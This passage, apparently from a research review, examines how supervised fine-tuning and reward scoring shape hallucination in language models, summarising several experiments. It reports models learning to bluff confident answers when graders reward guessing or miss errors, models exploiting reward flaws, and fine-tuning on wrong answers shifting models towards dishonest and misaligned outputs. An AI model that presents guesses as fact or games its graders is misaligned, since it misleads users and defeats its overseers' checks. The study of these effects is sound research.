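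To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model act while an expert shows what they would have done at each point the model reaches. Finished demonstrations can't provide this because they contain no response to the model's own choices. The researchers call learning to act from such recordings alone an open problem.

### What a score can teach

Goldberg's distinction between answers the model knows and answers it does not draws on a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. His example of a fact in the graph was the genre of *Star Wars*, "Sci-Fi", and his example of a missing fact was "Solo", the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Wrong demonstrations can also teach the model to withhold what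 it knows, rather than to answer with unfounded confidence.

SFT trains the model to give the demonstrator's answer whether or not the model has the fact stored, because the demonstrator does not know which facts are stored and the training loss does not measure it. Goldberg says the argument "provably holds". One can prove that SFT raises the probability of the answer in both cases, but not that the model will then make up answers to other questions.

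Goldberg also argues from learning theory that a learner that sees only correct examples can settle on a wrong rule if the demonstrator leaves out the examples that would refute it, as a careless one might. The learner can discover the mistake if it produces its own answers and is told which are wrong.

Reinforcement learning provides such feedback. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. To see how this works, let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

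$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. In the example of the three dates, the likeliest date is right 60% of the time and a sampled date 46% of the time, which gives these expected scores:

| Penalty $c$ | Answering pays above | Likeliest date | Sampled date | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −1.16 | 0 |
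| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −4.40 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should give the most likely date rather than sample one, which loses points. With a penalty of 3, it should say that it does not know. The model can learn this by trial and error even if nobody has worked out which facts it knows.

There are several practical difficulties. A model that never writes "I don't know" never receives a score for doing so, so Goldberg suggests first using SFT to teach it some abstentions. Either form of training might make it abstain too often. Schulman pointed out that the usual reward model predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer, but not by how much. A long answer may also be hard to score because it mixes many true statements with one false one.

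The scheme also depends on raters who recognise wrong answers. Suppose that raters catch a share $d$ of the wrong answers and score the rest as right. An answer with no chance of being right then earns

$$(1-d) - cd$$

on average, which is positive unless $c$ exceeds $(1-d)/d$. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers reported about a tenth as many errors in assertive answers as the researchers found. If $d$ were 0.1, bluffing would pay at any penalty below 9, even for a model that had no idea of the answer. Raters who do not master the subject can therefore undo the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT. Schulman had a similar worry, that human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

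Gao also expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration, since misplaced confidence lowers the reward, but warned that a model can exploit flaws in the reward. Developers often guard against this by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Gao objected that this penalty applies to corrections to the model's confidence as much as to any other change. A better penalty would be light for those corrections and heavy for other changes, but Gao had not worked out a design.

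### Objections to the argument

A commenter on Goldberg's note thought Schulman's account fits only light fine-tuning that leaves the stored facts unchanged. Developers commonly update the whole network. When they do, training on "Solo" could add the title to the graph, much as pretraining would, and the model would be telling the truth when it gave that title.

This is a fair point about the one fact, but it doesn't show what the model will do when a user asks about a film that no demonstration mentions. Becker and colleagues add that a model needs extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and that the SFT stage is comparatively small. Changing the stored facts can also do damage, as it did in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues that *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises. Kaplan and colleagues attribute much of that damage to interference between new facts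 and similar old ones. If they are right, full fine-tuning causes some hallucinations in a way that Schulman's argument doesn't cover, and a rise in false answers after SFT is not by itself evidence that the model has learnt to present guesses as fact.

Another objection is that the training loss rewards calibration. If a model gives too much probability to the statements it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down lowers its loss, and training should keep doing this until it no longer helps. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this reasoning to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Gao, by contrast, wrote that behaviour cloning gives a model no incentive to be calibrated.

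The two claims are compatible because Kalai and colleagues' claim concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts, while Gao's concerns whether the model acts as confidently as its knowledge warrants. If demonstrators hedge in 10% of their answers about dates, a model that hedges 10% of the time has the lowest loss, whether it knows nine dates in ten or two in ten. The probabilities also predict what demonstrators would write, which need not be true. If 60% of contractors would blame vincristine for kidney damage, a well-calibrated imitator gives that falsehood a probability of 0.6. If the demonstrators are accurate, however, the probabilities may still contain the information needed to correct the wording.

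Demonstrations can also include abstentions. Schulman recommended examples in which the writer expresses uncertainty, challenges a false premise or admits an error. In his view these teach the model how to do such things but not when. Suppose that demonstrators decline one question in five, that the model lacks the answer to one in five, and that the two groups of questions overlap only by chance. A model that declined exactly where the demonstrators did would produce these results:

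| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator answers | Answers with knowledge: 64% | Bluffs: 16% |
| Demonstrator declines | Declines needlessly: 16% | Declines rightly: 4% |

The overlap would probably be larger in practice, since people and models both tend to be ignorant of obscure facts. A model could also learn to be careful with questions that look obscure. Schulman said that models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Developers can also question the model first, as Becker and colleagues did, and write abstentions for what it does not know. Goldberg's claim that truthful answers require reinforcement learning is therefore too strong. It is most convincing for demonstrations that people wrote without checking what the model knew. Even there, OpenAI's finding that InstructGPT hallucinated less after SFT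 than before, which another reader of the note raised, counts against it.

### False statements from pretraining and grading

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will state some falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a set of statements, half from the training text and half random but plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them: anything above a certain probability counts as true. The theorem is

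$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is how often the model writes an error, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is how often it sorts a statement wrongly, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates but only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. A calibrated model that sorts 20% of birthday statements wrongly will therefore write a false one about 40% of the time or more.

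Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. The theorem implies that a model should hallucinate on these facts at a rate of at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result subtracts a correction for limited data, which lowers the bound only from 20% to 18% with 100 million training examples. With 10,000, roughly the number of SFT examples behind InstructGPT, the correction is larger than 20%, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the model has no other source for these facts, so it applies to pretraining much better than to SFT on top of it.

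Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the bound. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because the training text contains many answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that post-training has to give up this kind of calibration to get rid of them. A chatbot's false answers could therefore come from its base model, so they do not show that its demonstrators taught it to bluff. A researcher would at least have to compare the chatbot with its base model.

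Kalai and colleagues argue that the habit survives post-training because of how developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (the row for $c = 0$ in the table of penalties), so guessing can never lower the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used such grading. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

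They also tried a simple safeguard on four models from 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed, and if they did not, it abstained. The researchers scored the models on 4,326 factual questions, first without mentioning any penalty and then with a prompt that explained the scoring:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not explained | With the safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 explained | With the safeguard |
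|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the penalty was explained, the safeguard helped all four models. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

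The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage caution, but not how much developers have acted on that incentive. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Their explanation and Schulman's could both be true, but they differ on when bluffing should develop. If demonstrations teach a model to bluff, bluffing should appear or increase during SFT. If grading is the cause, bluffing should increase, or at least persist, as developers run reinforcement learning and choose between versions of the model.

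### Imitating experts who make mistakes

Gao's derivation doesn't require the demonstrator to make mistakes, but real demonstrators do. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a demonstrator's random mistakes hurt an imitator's performance. In their model, the learner tries to do as well as an ideal expert but sees a noisy version of that expert. At each step, with probability $\eta$, the noisy expert draws its action from some other distribution. In a language model, each step is a word.

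With a clean expert, the number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs does not directly depend on their length. Noise can multiply that number by about

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. If one word in a hundred is a slip, this factor is about 3 for an answer of 100 words, 155 for one of 500 words and 24,000 for one of 1,000 words. Fewer than 1% of 500-word demonstrations would be free of slips, so the learner rarely sees how the ideal expert would finish a long answer that had gone well up to that point. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no other method of learning from finished demonstrations avoids this exponential growth. Ordinary answers may be far from the worst case, since a reader can often see what a sentence with a misprint should have said.

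The number of rounds grows much more slowly, at most with the square of the length, if the learner writes its own answers and the noisy expert shows at every step what it would have written next. Ortega and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for a different problem. A contractor could hardly supply the next word at every point of a chatbot's draft, but another model can do so cheaply.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on the task of finding the remainder when the sum of 31 numbers is divided by 7. The expert had a 20% chance of making a mistake at each step, and wrote only noise after its first mistake. SFT and existing methods of learning from a teacher's feedback taught the student nothing, even after more than a million interactions, whereas the new method reached perfect accuracy. In a second test, on school mathematics, the researchers made the teacher model choose its words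 so erratically that it solved no problems. Only one variant of their method still taught the student anything useful from this near-random text, which is very different from what a layperson would write about medicine.

Most of the theorems assume that the learner knows how often the expert makes mistakes and what those mistakes look like. They also assume that the ideal expert's behaviour is among a finite set of behaviours the learner considers. None of them addresses whether the confidence of the learner's wording matches its accuracy, so they give more direct support to the claim that imitation can pass on mistakes than to the claim that it teaches unfounded confidence.

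One theorem covers unknown noise, on the condition that the ideal expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the noise never gives any single action a probability above $\rho$, the learner can recover the right choice as long as

$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1$$

The condition guarantees that the right action is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose that 60% of contractors do not know what vincristine does. If these contractors guess different organs, and no more than a fifth of them choose the same one, the left side is at most 0.72 and "nerves" remains the most common answer. If they all share a vague memory about cancer drugs and write "kidneys", the left side is 1.2. The theorem's guarantee then does not hold, and the most common answer is "kidneys", which is false.

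## Experiments that train models on facts they do not know

If Schulman is right, a model trained to state facts it does not know will also make up answers to other questions. To test this, researchers need demonstrations that differ only in whether the model already knows the answer, so they mostly take correct answers from databases and quizzes. Any harm then comes from the model not knowing the answers it is trained on, rather than from a writer's mistakes.

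### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that later studies build on. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions were typically about where a person was born or what the capital of a district is.

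Their method, SliCK, estimates how well the base model knows each answer. The researchers showed the model four solved examples of the same kind, followed by the question, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. Each time they recorded one main answer, for which the model always picked its most probable next word, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They then sorted the questions into four levels:

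| Level | Main answers (10) | Random answers (160) | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

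For Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the capital of Belize. A yes-or-no test of knowledge would not have shown this variation.

An answer counted as right only if it matched the database word for word. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong, and the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the database's answer. Some known facts may therefore have been classed as unknown, but probably not many, since the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

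### What happens as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same mix of question types, and varied the share of facts the model did not know from none to all. They trained a model on each set for 50 passes, by which point it could reproduce every training answer. They then tested each model on questions about other people and places.

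The models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when a model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. Models trained on sets with more unknown facts were less accurate throughout training, by up to 14 percentage points.

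A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could explain the lower accuracy even if the unknown facts did no harm. To test this, the researchers deleted the unknown facts and trained on the rest. When training stopped at peak accuracy, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, however, the models trained without unknown facts did clearly better, and their advantage grew with the share of the set that had been deleted. They also lost little accuracy between the peak and the fiftieth pass, so long training alone does not explain the fall in the other models.

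A simple formula summarises the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Accuracy is in percent, $k$ is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and passes. In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for that set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

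Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training, by up to 6 points across seven such kinds. For example, a model that had learned unknown facts about where places are could get worse at naming the founder of an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge, while Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between new facts and old ones.

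The models in this experiment gave only short answers and normally had no option to abstain, so a model that had lost a fact gave a false answer instead. The experiment measures false answers well, but it cannot show whether training on unknown facts makes a model's wording more confident.

### The value of partly known facts

In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues trained models on questions from a single level, again 6,142 of them, and compared the results with a natural mixture of levels. The last two columns cover only test questions whose answers the base model knew best:

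| Training questions | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known, at the peak | Highly known, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

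After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every set of examples. Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all of this damage.

The best training questions were the "maybe known" ones, which the base model sometimes answered correctly. A model trained on them got 69.9% of other maybe-known questions right, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on highly known facts, and it did almost as well on highly known questions. Data from contractors who wrote only about common knowledge would therefore be safe, but it might not teach the model to retrieve facts it half knows.

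Few developers would train a chatbot for 50 passes, so the figures for full training overstate the likely harm from ordinary SFT. A model trained on the natural mixture, in which over a third of the facts were unknown, lost only 1.7 points even after 50 passes. But stopping early is harder in practice, because a chatbot learns many tasks at once and each may have a different best stopping point.

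### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model answers when it does not know. They hypothesized that it defaults to the kind of answer given in its unfamiliar training examples.

The reasoning starts from the training loss. Suppose that a model knows nothing that would help it tell its unfamiliar questions apart. It can still lower the loss by making the same blind guess for all of them. If a share $f(y)$ of the unfamiliar examples has the answer $y$, and the model gives that answer the probability $P(y)$, the average loss is

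$$-\sum_y f(y)\log P(y)$$

The loss is lowest when $P(y) = f(y)$, so a model that does not know the answers does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the unfamiliar examples. On a multiple-choice test where A, B, C and D are equally common, the lowest possible loss without any knowledge is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the answers to the unfamiliar questions are only ever B and C, in equal numbers, it is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the model can halve its loss by learning this pattern without learning any facts.

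Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a base model released by Meta in 2023, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They counted a training question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right answer a probability below about 70%. They fine-tuned one model on a training set in which all four answer letters were equally common. They fine-tuned another on a set in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions still included all four letters. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C. The 2025 version of the paper reports similar behaviour in Mistral 7B, another small model.

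A preference for the letter B is harmless in itself. But if most of the unfamiliar examples in a chatbot's training set had specific, confident answers, the same mechanism would lead the chatbot to answer unfamiliar questions that way too.

### Abstentions in place of answers

Kang and colleagues also changed the answers to unfamiliar questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They drew 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models on the same questions with different answers:

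| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No increase in abstentions |

The control with randomly placed abstentions shows that the number of abstentions in the training data doesn't determine whether a model abstains at the right time. The abstentions have to fall on questions that the model itself cannot answer, and a contractor's honest abstentions would only sometimes do so.

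Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. They report accuracy only on the questions that the model chose to answer, but it is easy to work out what happened to all of them:

| Answer given to unknown training questions | When training stopped | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | At the peak | 43% | 57% | 0% |
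| "I don't know" | At the peak | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| The correct answer | After 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

At the peak, the abstentions removed 35 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about 7 right ones. They also removed most of the harm from long training, since accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%. The method works only if developers first find out what the model knows.

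Kang and colleagues found that the scoring used in reinforcement learning could also change how models fall back on unfamiliar questions. A right answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3. When an abstention also scored −3, the models increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar, since a guess could not score worse than an abstention. When an abstention scored 0, answering had the higher expected score only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the models increasingly abstained. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had used SFT to make the TriviaQA model say "I don't know" 40% of the time, much as Goldberg had suggested.

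Reward models had fallbacks of their own. If all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it came to give high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. Raters who know more than the reward model could cause this by approving claims that it has no means of checking. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a more cautious reward model on answers written by Llama 2 itself, which tended to be wrong wherever the subject was unfamiliar. They compared it with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers by measuring the share of true facts in longer texts:

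| Training | Biographies | Plots of films and books |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

An automatic system counted the true and false facts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet programme, the SFT model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. The SFT training answers were opening sentences from Wikipedia, which are detailed and unhedged whether or not Llama 2 knows the subject. According to Kang and colleagues, the SFT model gave about as much detail on works it did not know as on works it did. This roughly fits Schulman's argument,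 although the researchers did not measure how confident the wording was.

Llama 2 and PaLM 2 are old models, and fewer facts would be unfamiliar to a larger, newer one. But Becker and colleagues tested two newer, though still small, models with longer answers and also concluded that training on answers beyond the base model's knowledge drives hallucination.

### Wrong answers that the model already believes

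All the factual answers in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment were correct. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) separated whether a training answer is correct from whether it matches the model's own answer. They gave four base models multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and collected the questions each model got wrong. One training set paired these questions with the correct answers, and another paired them with the model's own wrong answers.

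The models trained on their own mistakes did better in 45 of 48 comparisons. For example, Llama 2 13B answered 52% of the medical questions in MMLU correctly after training on wrong answers to medical questions, but 35% after training on correct ones. It reached 55% after training on correct answers that it already knew. In one of the three exceptions, the same model did slightly better with the correct answers than with the wrong ones, at 36% against 34%, on questions from the same source as its training data.

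Ren and colleagues conclude that SFT works mainly by teaching a model to express what it already knows. They also found that putting the necessary facts in the prompt greatly reduced the harm from correct but unfamiliar answers. This supports giving the model the hospital leaflet along with the question about vincristine.

If a contractor and the model share a misconception, the contractor's answer may therefore do little further damage to the model's other knowledge, though it leaves the misconception in place. The experiment does not cover contractors who are wrong where the model is right, because all the wrong answers came from the model. Its training sets were also extreme. Every medical question in the harmful set had an answer that contradicted the model, whereas most of the claims that Becker and colleagues examined in OpenAssistant 1 were already known to their base model.

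### Answers that resist training

A false demonstration can do harm only if the model learns something from it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, found that models fail to learn a good deal of their fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters until the loss levelled off, then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question. An example counted as unlearned if the model never picked the right option in five attempts. On average, 15.3% of the examples across ten datasets were unlearned.

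Xue and colleagues attribute 18.7% of the failures to knowledge that the base model lacked and 13.2% to conflicts between the training answer and what the base model had already learned. Contradictions within the training data, forgetting of earlier examples and too little training account for another 46%, which leaves about a fifth unexplained.

On a set of medical questions, going from 2 training passes to 10 raised the share learned only from 65.3% to 66.8%. Further pretraining on texts about the missing subjects, followed by SFT, raised it to 82.1%. The small gain from extra passes fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a model has learned few unknown facts after 5 to 10 passes, although it learns all of them by the fiftieth.

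Xue and colleagues identified conflicts by looking for questions on which the base model gave a high probability to a wrong option. They describe these confident errors as resistant to correction. When they pretrained Qwen 7B further on texts about the subjects where conflicts occurred, the share of conflicts in one medical dataset fell from 14.5% to 10.7%, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 63.7%. This is only indirect evidence that confidence caused the resistance, because the improvement is modest and the texts may have supplied missing facts as well as reducing the model's confidence in wrong answers.

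In all these conflicts the training answer was right and the model was wrong. The loss does not depend on whether an answer is true, so a false demonstration should likewise have little effect when the model strongly favours the correct answer. If a base model gives a very high probability to vincristine damaging the nerves, one contractor's sentence about the kidneys would probably not change its answer. The sentence would be more likely to change the answer of a model that only weakly favoured the nerves. By this reasoning, unskilled demonstrators would do the most damage on specialised subjects that the model has only partly learned, and rather little on common knowledge.

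A more direct test suggests that firm beliefs give less protection than this. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five grades of wrongness. On new questions, the fine-tuned models wrote answers about as wrong as those in their training data. Yet when given a choice between a true and a false answer, the same models still assigned the true one a higher probability. A multiple-choice test like Xue and colleagues' could therefore count a false training answer as unlearned even though the chatbot already repeats it to users.

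The models' internal activity on neutral questions also shifted towards patterns associated with dishonesty and overconfidence, and it shifted further when the training answers were more wrong. For models trained on mathematics, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The mildest errors, such as one wrong step in a solution, most resemble a contractor's honest mistakes. However, a contractor's mistakes would be scattered among many correct answers, whereas every answer in these training sets was wrong, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had asked a model to produce the errors on purpose.

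## Experiments on why new facts cause false answers

Gekhman and colleagues found that a model that learns unknown facts starts to get known ones wrong, but accuracy figures alone do not explain why. Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations, which predict different patterns of damage:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Which new facts should do damage |
|---|---|---|
| A learned habit | The model learns to answer whether or not it has the answer stored | Any unknown facts, whatever the names in them look like |
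| Limited storage | New facts push out old ones | Any facts, once there are enough of them |
| Interference | New facts alter what the model has stored about similar things | Facts about things that resemble what the model already knows |

Schulman explains the false answers as a learned habit. If he is right, an oncologist's correct sentence about an obscure drug makes the model more likely to make things up about other subjects. If interference is the cause, the sentence mainly damages the model's stored facts about similar drugs, and developers could prevent this by protecting those facts. More than one explanation could be true.

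### The loss of known facts

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, mainly on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on facts it already knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed around 96%. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell to about 85%, compared with at least 95% without the unknown facts.

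Accuracy fell more on "maybe known" facts, which the model had only partly learned. In the small model, it fell from about 64% to 43%. This fits the earlier suggestion that unskilled demonstrators do the most damage on subjects the model has only partly learned.

However, training on highly known facts alone lowered accuracy on "weakly known" facts, which the base model almost never retrieves, from about 15% to 5%. Training on the mixture left it at about 14%. Removing every unfamiliar fact from the training data might therefore make the model worse at retrieving weakly known facts.

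### Invented places

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places, assigned each one to a random country, and taught the model these assignments. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

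A million city-like names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. Replacing the real countries with invented countries or codes made little difference, so the drop in accuracy depended on the places' names and not on the answers.

These results are strong evidence against limited storage as the cause of the false answers. They also fit a rough calculation. Identifying one of about 200 countries takes 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions take up about a megabyte, which is small for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A much larger set of new facts could still exceed the model's capacity.

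The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. They also measured how closely the base model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
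|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose steadily with similarity, as interference predicts. The invented-place experiments used only one kind of question, which helps isolate the effect of the name, but it is unclear how well the result applies to other areas, such as medical advice.

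### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each place $x$ has a list of numbers $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a list $u_y$. A single table of numbers $W$ stores all the facts, and the model reads out a score for each answer:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Because all facts share one table, training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also changes the scores for Milan:

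$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u \rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the training step, and $\bar u$ is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, learning about Bergadena has no effect on Milan.

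As an invented example, suppose that Italy leads Greece by 2 points in the scores for Milan, and that each training step moves Bergadena's scores 0.1 points towards Greece. With an overlap of 0.7, each step also moves Milan's scores 0.07 points towards Greece, and after 29 steps the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the same 29 steps move Milan's scores by only 0.29 points, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

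With many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel. The remaining disturbance still grows with the number of new facts and their overlap with the old one, which gives the approximation

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the old answer's lead, $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps, $d$ is the length of the lists, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A fact with a small lead is easier to overturn, which would explain why half-known facts suffered more.

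The formula predicts which names do more damage, but not how much. The identifiers' similarity to real cities was 0.45, which is far from zero, yet they did only a fifth as much damage as the city-like names. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but in the experiments the internal representations of held-out places moved by about 11% with city-like names and 5% with identifiers.

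Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had already described how training on one prompt affects the answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their formula for the first word of an answer. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, its log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$-\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

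$G$ measures how far the model's prediction for $x$ was from the training answer, $K$ measures how strongly a correction for $x$ carries over to $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified memory, $K$ reduces to the overlap between the two keys, together with a factor for the answers.

Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that a model may therefore use facts or phrases from its training answer to one question when it answers another. For instance, training on a correct answer about vincristine and nerve damage might make the model more likely to say "nerves" when asked about vinblastine, a related drug whose main side effect is on the bone marrow. An assured tone might carry over in the same way as phrases. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later and longer treatment, still describes this reuse as a hypothesis.

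### Two remedies

If new facts do harm by shifting the answers to old questions, training could penalise the shift. Kaplan and colleagues did this with *self-distillation*. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, kept a frozen copy, and continued training on all the facts with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

The second term grows as the model's probabilities for the words in the training examples move away from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The model can still learn where Bergadena is, but unnecessary changes increase the loss.

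When learning new facts is unnecessary, developers can instead restrict which parts of the network change. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately and hold much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues froze everything except the attention layers:

| Training method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on the new facts |
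|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78% | 95% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | 93% |
| Attention layers only | 93% | 1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78% | 94% |
| Standard SFT without the new facts | 96% | Not trained on them |

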